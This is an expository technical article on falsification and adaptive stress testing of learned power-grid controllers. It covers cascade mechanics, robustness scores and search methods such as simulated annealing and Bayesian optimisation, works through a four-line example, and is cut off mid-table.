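# Adaptive stress testing and falsification: searching for controller behavior that triggers cascading failures

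## Learned controllers, cascades and the search for failures

Adaptive stress testing and falsification use simulation to find conditions under which an automatic controller fails. A search algorithm picks outages, demand changes or sensor errors, records the outcome, and uses it to pick worse ones. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) lists autonomous vehicles and aircraft collision avoidance among the applications. Power grids are another natural application, because the failure of one component can cause others to fail.

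A learned controller is a control policy, usually a neural network, produced by training rather than written as explicit rules. It can perform well in every ordinary simulation and still take a harmful action after a rare combination of events. Reading the program will not reveal the mistake, because no line of code corresponds to it, and random tests may miss the combination.

### How a cascade proceeds

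A transmission grid carries high-voltage power from generators to the substations that supply towns and factories. Operators cannot send power from a given generator to a given customer, because the physics of the network determines how power divides among the available lines. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) explains that when a line drops out, its power redistributes across the remaining lines and may overload some of them.

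Every power line has a thermal limit. Above it, the conductor overheats and sags towards the ground, and the heat can damage transformers and cables. Automatic protection or a human operator will therefore usually disconnect ("trip") an overloaded line before the damage becomes irreversible. Neighbouring lines then carry its flow as well, and if one of them passes its own limit, it trips too. In a cascade, this process repeats, with each loss shifting load onto other components until they fail in turn. Grid researchers track cascades using the loading ratio $\rho$, a line's flow relative to its limit. A value near one means the line is close to overload, according to *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026).

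Meng, Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Multi-Stage Cascading Failure Mitigation*, give an example on a standard test network with 14 nodes and 20 lines. An earthquake destroys the line between nodes 4 and 5. Lines 2–4 and 4–9 then exceed their limits and trip. The grid may settle in this weakened state, but an aftershock that breaks one more line starts a second stage of failures. Lost lines can also split the network into islands, and an island whose generators cannot match its load loses power. Meng and colleagues also cite a real case in Ecuador on June 19, 2024, when the failure of a single line, Milagro–Zhoray, set off a chain of failures that left around 18 million people without power for about three hours.

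Operators guard against cascading failures with the N-1 criterion, which requires a grid of N components to stay within its limits after losing any one of them. The criterion does not cover the loss of two or more components at nearly the same time, called an N-k contingency.

### How a controller's action can start or extend one

A grid controller mainly works by changing how much the generators produce, which costs money, or by changing the layout of the network, which costs almost nothing. Layout changes include opening or closing a line, and splitting a substation so that the lines meeting there no longer all connect to each other. In a meshed grid, opening a well-chosen line can divert flow from a congested one.

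A line opened by a controller affects the rest of the grid in the same way as a line brought down by a storm. If the controller opens the wrong line in an intact grid, it starts the cascade itself. If it does so just after an outage, the grid faces two losses when it was built to survive only one. The controller may also be unable to undo its action. In Grid2Op, the simulator that most of this research uses, a disconnected line can't be reconnected until a cooldown period ends, and each simulated step lasts five minutes.

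Harmful actions are common enough in these simulators that benchmark designers have to manage them. In *RL2Grid*, Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues (2025) sampled the available layout changes and ranked them by survival rate, roughly the share of time steps the grid runs without collapse when the controller uses that change. A collapse means that demand goes unmet or that part of the grid is disconnected from the rest. The benchmark's easier tasks offer only the top-ranked changes.

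A controller can also affect how a cascade ends by adjusting only generator output, without switching any lines. Meng and colleagues trained a controller to do this during successive line losses and compared it with fixed rules. With every generator running at full power, the 14-node grid survived 93.3% of the simulated episodes, but a 118-node grid survived only 8.4%. With the learned controller, the grids survived 95.5% and 97.8%, respectively, over 1,000 test episodes each. These are good averages, but the smaller grid still failed in about 45 episodes, and an engineer cannot learn from a survival rate which sequences of events caused those failures or whether a different action would have prevented them.

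### Where learned controllers stand in 2026

Line-switching controllers trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by a numerical reward) are still found mostly in research benchmarks. RTE, the French transmission operator, started the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions in 2019 and built Grid2Op as their simulator. RL2Grid, which MIT researchers developed with RTE and other grid operators, has 39 tasks on grids of up to 118 substations and 186 lines. In each task, the controller must keep the grid running for a simulated month. Marchesini and colleagues report that existing learning methods struggle with these tasks. *MARL2Grid-TR* (Marchesini, Boguslawski and colleagues, 2026), a successor to RL2Grid, divides control among several learned agents and also uses RTE's simulator.

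The entries that do well are rarely neural networks alone. *Physics Informed Reinforcement Learning with Gibbs Priors for Topology Control* (2026) notes that successful approaches typically shorten the list of possible actions beforehand or try out candidate actions in a simulator before choosing one. A test of such a controller has to cover the whole system, because a fault may be in the shortened list or the internal simulator rather than in the network.

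In control rooms, learned controllers and similar tools usually advise human operators. *GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes one such tool used by TenneT, the Dutch transmission operator. Each evening it proposes some 20 to 30 switching plans for the next day, covering a small part of the Dutch grid with nine controllable substations, and a human operator chooses among them. It relies on load-flow calculations and optimisation rather than a trained policy, so it is not a learned controller in the sense used here. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025) observes that the first AI-based tools in transmission control rooms still only assist operators. Britain's system operator, NESO, investigated software that optimises network layout and found that it was used only in test environments or for limited control-room support. Only a handful of transmission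 operators were in the early stages of using machine learning for it. The next step may come from AINETUS, an open-source operator assistant whose partners include RTE and TenneT. LF Energy, which hosts the project, says its learned agents train in Grid2Op, and Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports plans to move the assistant from simulation to real operation.

At least one transmission operator uses a learned component in live control. Swissgrid, the Swiss operator, turned a decision-support tool into a fully automatic "autopilot" between January and May 2025 (Swissgrid, 2026). The autopilot activates control energy, which an operator calls on at short notice when generation and consumption drift apart. According to slides from Swissgrid's *BGM Partner Meeting* (2025), it makes 96% of all such activations. A machine-learned model forecasts the imbalance and a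 conventional optimiser then picks the cheapest mix of reserves, so the learned part does not choose the action directly. No part of the system opens lines.

The autopilot still illustrates how a change in the environment can disrupt a learned component. A new pricing rule, due in January 2026, would encourage market participants to correct imbalances themselves. Swissgrid expected the forecasting model, trained on two years of data from under the old rule, to miss this reaction, so that the autopilot's activation would add to the market's correction and overshoot. It proposed combining the model with another trained on recent data.

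Other operators are more cautious. PJM runs the grid for a large part of the eastern United States, and its strategy chief Khan (2026) writes in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, "We're not talking about autonomous operation of the grid". Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* points out that protection schemes already use automatic switching as a corrective measure. Switching decisions learned through training would be new.

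Outside the control room, learned systems have started to adjust the heating and cooling of buildings and to shift household demand to cheaper hours. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* warns that AI could make erratic decisions in emergencies that its training data hardly covered. In RAND's simulations, the performance of the whole grid began to decline as more operators gained AI capabilities, because operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected actions.

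### A four-line example

A small invented grid, with made-up figures simple enough to check by hand, makes the rest easier to follow.

Four parallel lines supply a town. Each can carry at most 40 megawatts (MW), and the lines in service share the town's demand equally. Demand is between 90 and 115 MW.

| Lines in service | Load per line at 90 MW | Load per line at 115 MW | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
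| 4 | 22.5 MW | 28.75 MW | within limits |
| 3 | 30 MW | 38.3 MW | within limits |
| 2 | 45 MW | 57.5 MW | both lines trip, supply lost |

The grid therefore satisfies the N-1 criterion at every level of demand, and no pair of losses is survivable.

Events unfold in two steps. In step 1 each line may fail with probability 0.001, and at most one does. In step 2 chance sets the demand, then the controller acts, and then each remaining line may fail with probability 0.001, again at most one. The controller can leave the lines alone or open one of them. (With identical parallel lines, opening one never helps. In a meshed grid it sometimes does, which is why real controllers have the option.)

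The controller causes harm in only one case. When three lines are in service and demand is between 92 and 94 MW, which happens with probability 0.02, it opens one of them. Each line was carrying about 31 MW, well within its limit. The remaining two must now carry 46 to 47 MW each, so both trip and the town loses its supply. These demands are near the bottom of the range, where an engineer looking for trouble under heavy load would not think to check.

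The field's terms apply directly to this example. The *system under test* is the controller, which runs inside a simulator of the system it controls. Here the simulator is just the arithmetic that divides demand among the lines. A *disturbance* is anything the controller does not choose, which here means the line failure in step 1, the demand, and the line failure in step 2. The *disturbance model* is the probability distribution over disturbances in each state, and it includes both the 0.001 and the 0.02. A *run* is one simulation from start to end under one sequence of disturbances.

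The *requirement* is the condition that every run should satisfy. In the example, no line in service may ever carry more than 40 MW, which here is equivalent to keeping the town supplied. Corso and colleagues call this kind of requirement a safety property because it rules out some bad event. A single concrete run in which that event occurs is enough to refute it. A requirement that something good eventually happens is harder to refute by simulation, because the good event could still happen after the simulation stops.

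### Three different tasks

Corso and colleagues write $\mathbf{x}$ for a sequence of disturbances, $p(\mathbf{x})$ for its likelihood under the disturbance model, $f(\mathbf{x})$ for the resulting history of the system, and $\psi$ for the requirement. They treat the controller and the simulator as fixed, so only the disturbances can change the outcome. Some learned controllers pick their actions partly at random, so a tester has to fix the random seed or treat it as another disturbance. Corso and colleagues use this notation to separate three tasks.

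Falsification looks for any failure at all:

$$\text{find } \mathbf{x} \text{ such that } f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

The failing run it returns is a *counterexample*. In the four-line grid, one possible counterexample is losing line 1 in step 1 and line 2 in step 2, at a demand of 100 MW. This run violates the requirement but reveals nothing about the controller, which had done nothing wrong when the second line failed.

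Most-likely-failure analysis asks for the failing sequence that the disturbance model rates as most probable:

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{x}} \; p(\mathbf{x}) \quad \text{such that} \quad f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi.$$

If the demand window is treated as a single event, the loss of line 1 followed by a demand between 92 and 94 MW has probability 0.001 × 0.02, or 0.00002. Losing line 1 and then line 2, at any other demand, has a probability of about 0.001 × 0.001, or 0.000001. The controller's mistake is about twenty times as likely as that double outage, so it ranks first in this task.

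Estimation asks how often the system fails overall:

$$P_{\text{fail}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\mathbf{1}\{f(\mathbf{x}) \notin \psi\}\right],$$

where the bracketed term is 1 for a failing run and 0 for any other. Some line fails in step 1 with probability 0.004, and a demand in the bad window follows with probability 0.02, which gives 0.00008 for failures that the controller causes. Double outages outside the window add 0.004 × 0.98 × 0.003, or about 0.000012. The total is roughly 0.000092, about one run in 11,000, and random sampling needs a great many runs to measure anything so rare.

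The tasks depend on the disturbance model to different degrees. A counterexample is valid even if the model's probabilities are wrong, as long as its disturbances can really occur. The most likely failure depends on the relative probabilities, while the estimate depends on their actual values. If the true failure rate of a line were 0.002 instead of 0.001, the counterexample would still be valid and the controller's mistake would still be the most likely failure, but the overall probability would rise from 0.000092 to about 0.00021. A rough model is therefore enough for an engineer who wants something to fix, but someone deciding whether to certify the controller usually needs the estimate, which requires an accurate model.

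### Why testers treat the controller as a black box

The flaw in the four-line controller is easy to see because the controller's description states it. Nobody has such a description of a trained network. The obvious way to get one would be to prove from the network's weights what it does in every situation. *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification, which proves that all possible behaviours of a model satisfy the requirement, from testing, which evaluates a selected subset of them. Verification gives the stronger result but scales poorly.

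Such proofs exist for small neural networks, but Corso and colleagues judge that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for them. Even with a small network, a proof for a grid would have to cover the lines and the demand together with the controller, because the requirement concerns all three. It would have to handle the nonlinear equations for alternating-current power flow. A simulated month in five-minute steps has more than 8,000 steps, and a disturbance could occur at any of them. A single substation in the larger RL2Grid tasks can have over 65,000 configurations. If the controller runs its own simulations before acting, the proof has to cover those too.

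Testers therefore usually treat the system as a black box, feeding in disturbances and recording the outputs. The term is slightly misleading, since the people who trained the network can read every weight in it. Corso and colleagues also count a system as a black box when it is too complex to reason about explicitly, and even a system with a fully known design may count if that knowledge does not help the analysis. Sometimes testers also lack access to the internals. Sitorus and colleagues test a ship's collision-avoidance system in a simulation that can combine models from several suppliers, who may hide how their models work to protect intellectual property.

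The amount of access that remains varies and limits the choice of search method. Some methods only require running the simulator on a complete sequence of disturbances and getting back the finished run. Others require advancing the simulator one step at a time from a given state, or reading that state to choose the next disturbance. In the ship simulation, only part of the state is available to the search, so Sitorus and colleagues gave it a memory of its earlier observations. Whatever the access, a pass or fail result gives a search little guidance because almost every run passes. Most methods therefore use a robustness score, which measures how far a run stayed from violating the requirement.

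## Scoring how close a run came to a cascade

The four-line grid survives the loss of one line at a demand of either 95 MW or 115 MW, but each remaining line has 8.3 MW to spare in the first run and only 1.7 MW in the second. A search needs a score that distinguishes such runs, and the definition of that score largely determines what the search can find.

### From a requirement to a number

Engineers often write the requirement in signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for statements about quantities that change over time. Its smallest statements compare a quantity with a threshold, such as "the flow on line 3 is at most 40 MW". Larger statements combine these using "and", "or", "not" and time operators, chiefly "always" (□) and "eventually" (◇). In an aviation example from Corso and colleagues, two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet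 apart vertically at the same moment.

Every STL statement has a robustness score as well as a truth value. For a single comparison, the score is the distance to the threshold. "And" and "always" take the lowest of the scores they combine, since one violation is enough to break them. "Or" and "eventually" take the highest, and "not" reverses the sign. A positive score means the run satisfied the requirement, and a negative score means it did not. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) gives the example of a simulated car that must not exceed a speed of 120 in its first 20 seconds. A run that peaks at 119.6 in that period scores about +0.4, and one that reaches 120.2 scores about −0.2.

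For a grid, let $m_i(t)$ be the margin on line $i$ at step $t$, meaning its limit minus its flow. The requirement that no line ever exceeds its limit, and its score $r$, are

$$\Box \bigwedge_i \left(m_i(t) \ge 0\right), \qquad r_{\text{limit}} = \min_t \, \min_i \, m_i(t).$$

The score is simply the smallest margin on any line at any step.

A conductor takes time to heat up, so a brief overload may do no harm. An engineer might therefore require only that no overload lasts longer than $T$ steps. Put in STL terms, at every step each line must be within its limit either then or at one of the next $T$ steps:

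$$\Box \bigwedge_i \Diamond_{[0,T]} \left(m_i(t) \ge 0\right), \qquad r_{\text{duration}} = \min_i \, \min_t \, \max_{0 \le k \le T} m_i(t+k).$$

Suppose a line with a 40 MW limit carries 36, 43, 41, 38, 39 and 35 MW in six steps, and $T$ is 2. The margins are 4, −3, −1, 2, 1 and 5 MW. Under the strict limit, the run scores the lowest margin, −3, which is a violation. Under the duration rule, the largest margins in each window of three steps are 4, 2, 2 and 5, so the run passes with the lowest of these, 2. If the fourth flow were 42 MW instead of 38, the overload would last three steps and the score would be −1.

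The duration score is in megawatts even though the rule concerns time. An overload that lasts exactly $T$ steps and then drops steeply can score as safe by a wide margin, although one more step would have broken the rule. Other definitions of robustness measure time instead, such as how long before a deadline the required event occurs, as Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019) note in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*.

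### Scores that measure the damage

Researchers who study cascades often score how much damage one did. A common measure is the share of demand not served (DNS), which *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs for Cascading Failure Prediction in Power Grids* (2026) defines as

$$\text{DNS} = 1 - \frac{\text{demand served after the cascade}}{\text{demand before the cascade}}.$$

Some studies use the fraction itself, called the yield. *A study of cascading failures in real and synthetic power grid topologies* (2016) counts a yield below 0.8 as a large blackout. Others count failed lines, which *Power Grid Vulnerability to Geographically Correlated Failures* (2012) uses as a sign of how long recovery would take. That paper also records how many separate pieces the grid ends up in and how many rounds of failures occur before it settles. For learned controllers in Grid2Op, *On the Definition of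 Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) counts the steps until the grid fails.

| Score | What it measures | Value if nothing trips |
|---|---|---|
| Line margin | spare capacity on the tightest line | differs from run to run |
| Voltage margin | lowest voltage, minus the lowest tolerable one | differs from run to run |
| Unserved load | share of demand lost | 0 |
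| Lines tripped | number or share of lines lost | 0 |
| Time to collapse | steps until the grid fails | full length of the run |
| Frequency change after a split | how fast each separated part speeds up or slows down | none |

Unserved load, lines tripped and time to collapse rank failures well, and they can guide a search on a large grid where the cascade stops after a few lines trip. But they don't distinguish between runs in which nothing trips, and nothing trips in most runs. In *Physics-Informed Graph Neural Jump ODEs*, 71% of the simulated outages on one test grid and 84% on another were safe, even though the simulation picked heavily loaded lines more often.

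Some failures show up in voltage or frequency but not in line flows. The same simulation fails any node whose voltage drops below 0.8 of its nominal value, so the voltage margin is the lowest voltage, as a fraction of nominal, minus 0.8. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) simulates double line failures and, when the grid splits, computes how fast the frequency changes in each part from that part's power imbalance and the capacity of its running plants that provide inertia. This rate is a graded measure, but it is available only after the grid has split.

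*Diagnosis as Percolation on an Evidence Graph* (2026) tested on four grids whether the position of the lost line could be used to judge an outage without simulating it. It measured position by betweenness, which reflects how many shortest paths through the network use a line. Lines with high betweenness appeared in cascades more often on most of the grids, but the betweenness of the line that failed first correlated only weakly with the demand lost, between −0.10 and +0.29 depending on the grid.

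### Jumps and mismatched units

When a cascade is possible, a small change in the disturbances can produce a large change in the score, though many search methods assume the change will be small. In the four-line grid with three lines in service, the margin is 8.6 MW at a demand of 94.1 MW. At 93.9 MW, the controller opens a line and the margin is −7.0 MW. Because the margin jumps as demand crosses 94 MW, the score does not show beforehand that the failure is near.

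The minimum and maximum operators in STL cause a milder problem. When a different line becomes the one closest to its limit, the score bends sharply but does not jump. Corso and colleagues mention smooth approximations that round off such bends. These cannot remove the jumps that occur when a relay trip or a switching action changes the flows themselves.

When a requirement covers more than one quantity, the choice of units affects which quantity sets the score. Suppose the rule is that no line may exceed its limit and no voltage may fall below 0.8 of nominal, and the lowest voltage in a run is 0.95. The voltage margin is 0.15. Because "and" takes the lower score, the run scores 0.15 whether the tightest line has 10 MW to spare or 1.7 MW. The lines don't affect the score until one comes within 0.15 MW of its limit. If the engineer measures voltage in volts instead, the voltage margin runs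 into the thousands, and the line margin sets the score.

When margins are measured in different units, the one with larger numbers can mask the other, which Zhang and colleagues call the *scale problem*. In their example, a car's engine speed is in the thousands and its road speed in the tens, and switching from revolutions per minute to revolutions per hour makes the masking worse. Dividing each margin by its limit removes the units, and for a power line the result is one minus the loading ratio. Corso and colleagues caution that normalising requires knowing each variable's range, which a tester may not know beforehand.

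Zhang and colleagues keep the scores separate. In each round, a bandit algorithm (a method for choosing repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs) picks one part of the requirement to try to violate, favouring parts whose score has been falling. Their search performed almost identically whatever the units, and outperformed Breach, an established falsification tool. *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis* (2020) applies constrained optimisation to the same problem.

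Merging damage measures into one index can also hide how far a failure spread. In *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (2026), wind brings down 1.3 lines on average and cascading then takes out another 8.6, more than six for each line lost to the wind. The combined index, which also covers load shedding and the splitting of the network, is 0.0383 on a scale where 1 is the worst, which the study describes as relatively low severity.

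### A search that moves away from the failure

Suppose line 1 of the four-line grid has failed and no other line fails by chance. The remaining three share the demand $d$, so as long as the controller leaves them alone the margin is

$$40 - \frac{d}{3}.$$

A simple local search changes the demand by 1 MW in either direction and keeps whichever value gives the lower margin. Starting at 100 MW, it compares 99 MW (margin 7.0 MW) with 101 MW (margin 6.3 MW) and moves up. It continues to 115 MW, the top of the range, where the margin is 1.7 MW and every line is still within its limit. The search stops there without finding a counterexample, but this doesn't prove that the controller is safe. Between 92 and 94 MW, the controller opens a line and cuts off the town, and every step moved the search further from that band.

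The score accurately measures how heavily the lines are loaded, but it is a poor guide to this failure because the controller's mistake does not depend on heavy load. A search that happened to start at 91 MW would enter the band on its way up, and with a single variable, restarting from many different demands would soon find the band too. A real grid has many loads and thousands of steps, so it has far too many possible starting points to rely on restarts.

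### Using the controller's own preferences

A neural-network controller typically computes a score for each available action and takes the action with the highest score. Let $g$ be the score for "leave the lines alone" minus the score for "open a line". The controller opens a line when $g$ is negative, so a search that lowers $g$ looks for situations in which the controller is about to open one.

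For illustration, let $g = |d - 93| - 1$, which is negative exactly between 92 and 94 MW. The search now minimises the margin plus $w \times g$, where the weight $w$ sets how much the preference counts. With $w = 1$:

| Demand | Margin | Gap $g$ | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115 MW | 1.7 | 21 | 22.7 |
| 105 MW | 5.0 | 11 | 16.0 |
| 100 MW | 6.7 | 6 | 12.7 |
| 95 MW | 8.3 | 1 | 9.3 |
| 93 MW | −6.5 | −1 | −7.5 |

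From 100 MW the search now moves down and reaches the band within a few steps. The weight $w$ must be greater than one third, because above the band each megawatt cut from demand raises the margin by one third and lowers the gap by one. With $w = 0.1$ the search goes back up to 115 MW. Adaptive stress testing requires a similar choice of weights because it adds the likelihood of the disturbances to its score. Whatever the weight, the tester should judge failure by the margin alone, since a combined score can be negative without any overload.

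The extra term has some theoretical support. *A Geometric Theory of Decision Boundaries in Structured Markov Decision Processes* (2026) points out that near the boundary between two actions, a small change in the state can alter which action is best. Still, the example is easier than most real cases because its gap narrows steadily from 20 MW away. A trained network's preference might instead stay flat and then flip just above 94 MW, which would give the search no more guidance than it had without the extra term. Many near-ties are also between two harmless actions. Measuring the gap towards a particular dangerous action, as here, avoids some of these false leads, but the tester has to know which action to suspect.

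Zolfagharian and colleagues (2022), in *A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, use a more general version in their tool STARLA. They take the probability of the chosen action, subtract that of the runner-up, and average the difference over the run:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\left(P(a_t \mid s_t) - \max_{a \ne a_t} P(a \mid s_t)\right),$$

where $a_t$ is the action chosen in state $s_t$ and $n$ is the number of steps. STARLA looks for runs in which this value and the controller's reward are low and a predicted probability of failure is high. With equal numbers of test runs, it found an average of 2,367 failing runs against 1,789 for random testing on a pole-balancing task, and 466 against 390 on a task with an underpowered car. The comparison with random testing covers all three terms together, so it does not show how much the preferences contributed. Averaging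 is also a poor fit for grids. If the gap is 0.9 throughout an 8,000-step month except for one step at 0.01, the average changes by about 0.0001. The lowest gap in the run would be a better signal.

Either version requires the controller's scores for the actions it did not take. A tester who has the trained network can read these scores directly, but a supplier's packaged controller may return only the chosen action. If the controller also simulates actions before choosing one, the tester needs the final rankings after simulation, because the network's raw output could be misleading.

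Tjhay and colleagues treat the grid controller as a black box, so the tester does not need the network's weights. They search for errors of up to 10% in the controller's measurements that lower the value of its preferred action. To find them, they nudge each measurement slightly up and down and use the change in that value to estimate which way to push. This takes two queries per measurement, so a large grid requires many queries. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes FalsifyAI, a tool that tracks coverage, or how much of the network's behaviour the tests have exercised. It keeps disturbances that increase coverage as starting points for further search.

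### Remedies for flat and misleading scores

The gains from other remedies were measured on simulated vehicles, robots and control exercises, so they may not carry over to grids. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) show how much a search's performance depends on its score. They compared MDPFuzz, an existing tool guided largely by the controller's reward, with their own method, Prior Random Testing (PRT), which ignores the reward. PRT spreads tests evenly over the possible starting conditions, beginning with those the tester expects to be hardest. They ran the methods on well-trained controllers that failed in fewer than 1 in 200 random tests and counted how many tests each method needed to find a first failure.

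| Task | Reward in runs that pass | MDPFuzz | Random | PRT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole on a cart | always the same | 2,341 | 492 | 63 |
| Landing a spacecraft | low in some safe regions | 616 | 533 | 70 |
| Driving an underpowered car uphill | low around the failures | 96 | 2,177 | 444 |

The guided search needed almost five times as many tests as random sampling when the score was flat, but fewer than a twentieth as many when the score was informative. PRT beat random testing on all three tasks, but it did worse than MDPFuzz on the car because the failures were not quite where Lin and colleagues had expected. On a simulated walking robot, PRT's lead over several rival methods was not statistically significant.

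In the four-line grid, a tester would probably start at 115 MW, but testing nine evenly spaced demands from 90 to 115 MW would still reach the fatal band, because one of them is 93.1 MW. Even spacing soon becomes impractical as the number of variables grows. The walking robot's starting position has 47 variables, and testing just two values of each in every combination would take over 100 trillion tests.

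*DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the pass-or-fail result with a predicted score between 0 and 1. It trains a model on the observations and actions logged at every step of the controller's training. For a new starting condition, the model generates several possible runs without using the simulator. At each step it predicts the chance that the run ends there and the chance that such an ending is a failure. The score is the product of these two chances, summed over the run, and only the most promising conditions are run in the simulator. With the same number of simulator runs, the best version of *DreamTest* found 29% more new failures than the strongest competing method on a parking task, 22% more on a walking robot and 79% more on a driving task.

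The method requires the full log, which can be out of date. When Xu and colleagues reran parking tests with the finished controller, 71 tests logged as failures passed because the controller had improved since.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues keep the usual robustness score but ask a large language model to propose each new input. Along with the score, they give the model the names of the quantities, their values over the run and the moment when the score was lowest. On 14 of 21 requirements from ARCH-COMP, a competition for verification and falsification tools, this method needed fewer simulations on average than any existing tool. On six requirements, the model usually succeeded on its first attempt, before it had any score to work from. The names of the quantities may have been enough in those cases, or the model may have seen the public benchmarks during training.

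*Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (Kötz, Sjöberg and Åkesson, 2026) learns equations for how the system behaves and uses them to compute an input that should violate the requirement. The input is then tried on the actual system, and if it does not cause a violation, the equations are refitted. On the 2024 ARCH-COMP benchmarks, this method needed orders of magnitude fewer experiments than methods that do not model the system's dynamics. But the learned equations describe smooth change, so they may be a poor match for a grid in which lines trip abruptly.

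## Black-box and Bayesian optimization of disturbances

Once every run has a score, falsification becomes a minimisation problem. The search picks a list of numbers that describes the disturbances, gets one score from the simulator, and uses the scores so far to choose the next list, until a score falls below zero.

### Turning disturbances into a short list of numbers

A day's demand at one substation, in five-minute steps, is 288 numbers. Setting each one separately would mostly produce jagged curves unlike real demand. Testers therefore search over demand at only a few *control points* and fill in the rest by a fixed rule, either holding each value until the next point or drawing a smooth curve through the points. With a control point every four hours, seven numbers describe the day's demand. Each outage adds three more: which line fails, when, and for how long. A test with one varying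 load and two outages therefore has 13 numbers to search over.

Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues' running example, a car problem, works the same way. The throttle has seven control points and the brake three, spread evenly over 50 seconds, so the search covers ten numbers instead of two continuous curves.

Every such choice excludes some runs before the search begins. With four hours between control points, no run can contain a twenty-minute dip in demand, and a list with room for two outages cannot produce a run with three. Restricting the values can be even more harmful. FalCAuN, a falsification tool, tries only throttle settings of 0, 50 and 100 on the car problem. If a tester restricted demand in the four-line grid to 90, 102.5 and 115 MW, no search could reach the band between 92 and 94 MW where the controller fails.

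*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how much the input format matters. The competition runs most problems in two versions. In one, the tools choose their own input format within loose rules, and in the other they must use constant steps of a set length. Even random sampling, which uses no optimiser, gave very different results in the two versions. It took 38.6 simulations on average to make a neural-network controller violate its requirement with free inputs, and 277.2 with fixed ones. The difference was reversed for a requirement that a car stay in first gear for 2.5 seconds after shifting into it. Random sampling found a violation in one run out of ten with free inputs, after 923 simulations, but in all ten with fixed inputs, after 20.5 on average.

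### Simulated annealing and evolutionary search

A search that accepts only improvements walks away from the fatal band in the four-line grid. *Simulated annealing* sometimes accepts a worse result. In each round it makes a random change to the disturbances and runs the simulator. If the score falls, it keeps the change. If the score rises by $\Delta$, it keeps the change with probability

$$e^{-\Delta/T},$$

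where the "temperature" $T$ starts high and falls as the search goes on. Suppose line 1 has failed and the search is at 115 MW. A move back to 105 MW raises the margin by 3.3 MW. At $T = 5$ the search accepts that move about half the time, and at $T = 0.5$ about once in 800 times. So it has a fair chance of wandering into the band early on and almost none later.

*Evolutionary search* runs a population of candidates, discards those with the highest scores, and makes new candidates by altering or combining the rest. CMA-ES, a widely used version, samples each generation from a normal distribution. It then shifts the distribution towards the best candidates and stretches it in the directions that lowered the score. If the first distribution is wide, a candidate might land in the band by chance. Otherwise the distribution moves to 115 MW, because the margin falls steadily in that direction.

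In the 2026 competition, the tools ATheNA and ForeSee used annealing and CMA-ES, respectively. ATheNA combines the usual robustness score with a second score that its developers wrote by hand for each requirement after reverse-engineering the model. Its results therefore depend partly on human knowledge that a tester may not have about a trained controller.

### Bayesian optimisation

Simulated annealing and evolutionary search make limited use of earlier runs, which matters much more when a simulation takes an hour than when it takes a second. Ramezani, Šehić and colleagues (2022), in *Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems using Bayesian Optimization*, recommend methods that build a model of the score when simulations are slow. One such method, Bayesian optimisation, fits a fast statistical model to all the scores so far and uses it to pick the next run.

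The model is usually a *Gaussian process*. For any list of disturbances $x$, tried or untried, it gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ that measures how uncertain the prediction is. Both depend on a rule for how similar two scores should be, given the distance between their inputs. A common rule is

$$k(x, x') = s^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

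Here $s$ is the typical size of the variation in the score, and $\ell$ is the *length scale*, roughly the distance over which scores should stay alike. Let $\mathbf{r}$ hold the scores from the runs so far, $K$ the values of $k$ between every pair of those runs, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the values of $k$ between $x$ and each of them. With $m$ as the score that the model assumes before seeing any data, the prediction and its variance are

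$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}(\mathbf{r} - m), \qquad \sigma^2(x) = s^2 - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

At a point the search has already tried, the prediction equals the observed score and the uncertainty is zero. Far from every tried point, the prediction returns to $m$ and the uncertainty to $s$.

An *acquisition function* turns these two numbers into a decision about where to look next. One of the simplest is the lower confidence bound,

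$$a(x) = \mu(x) - \beta\,\sigma(x),$$

which is an optimistic guess at how low the score at $x$ could be. The search picks the $x$ where $a(x)$ is lowest. That can be a point with a low predicted score or one where the model is very unsure, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to the second kind. The whole loop is:

1. Run a first batch of disturbances, drawn at random or spaced evenly. If any score is negative, stop.
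2. Fit the Gaussian process to all the scores so far.
3. Find the $x$ with the lowest $a(x)$. This is quick, since it uses only the formulas and not the simulator.
4. Run the simulator on that $x$. If the score is negative, return the run as a counterexample. Otherwise add the score to the data and go back to step 2.
5. Stop when the simulation budget is used up.

Ordinary optimization looks for the lowest score, but falsification can stop at the first negative score. Ramezani and colleagues therefore also tested an acquisition function that favors points likely to fail over points that merely improve on the best run so far.

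### One pass on the four-line grid

Suppose again that line 1 has failed and no other line fails by chance, so demand is the only number left to choose. The first batch is six evenly spaced trials:

| Demand | 90 MW | 95 MW | 100 MW | 105 MW | 110 MW | 115 MW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
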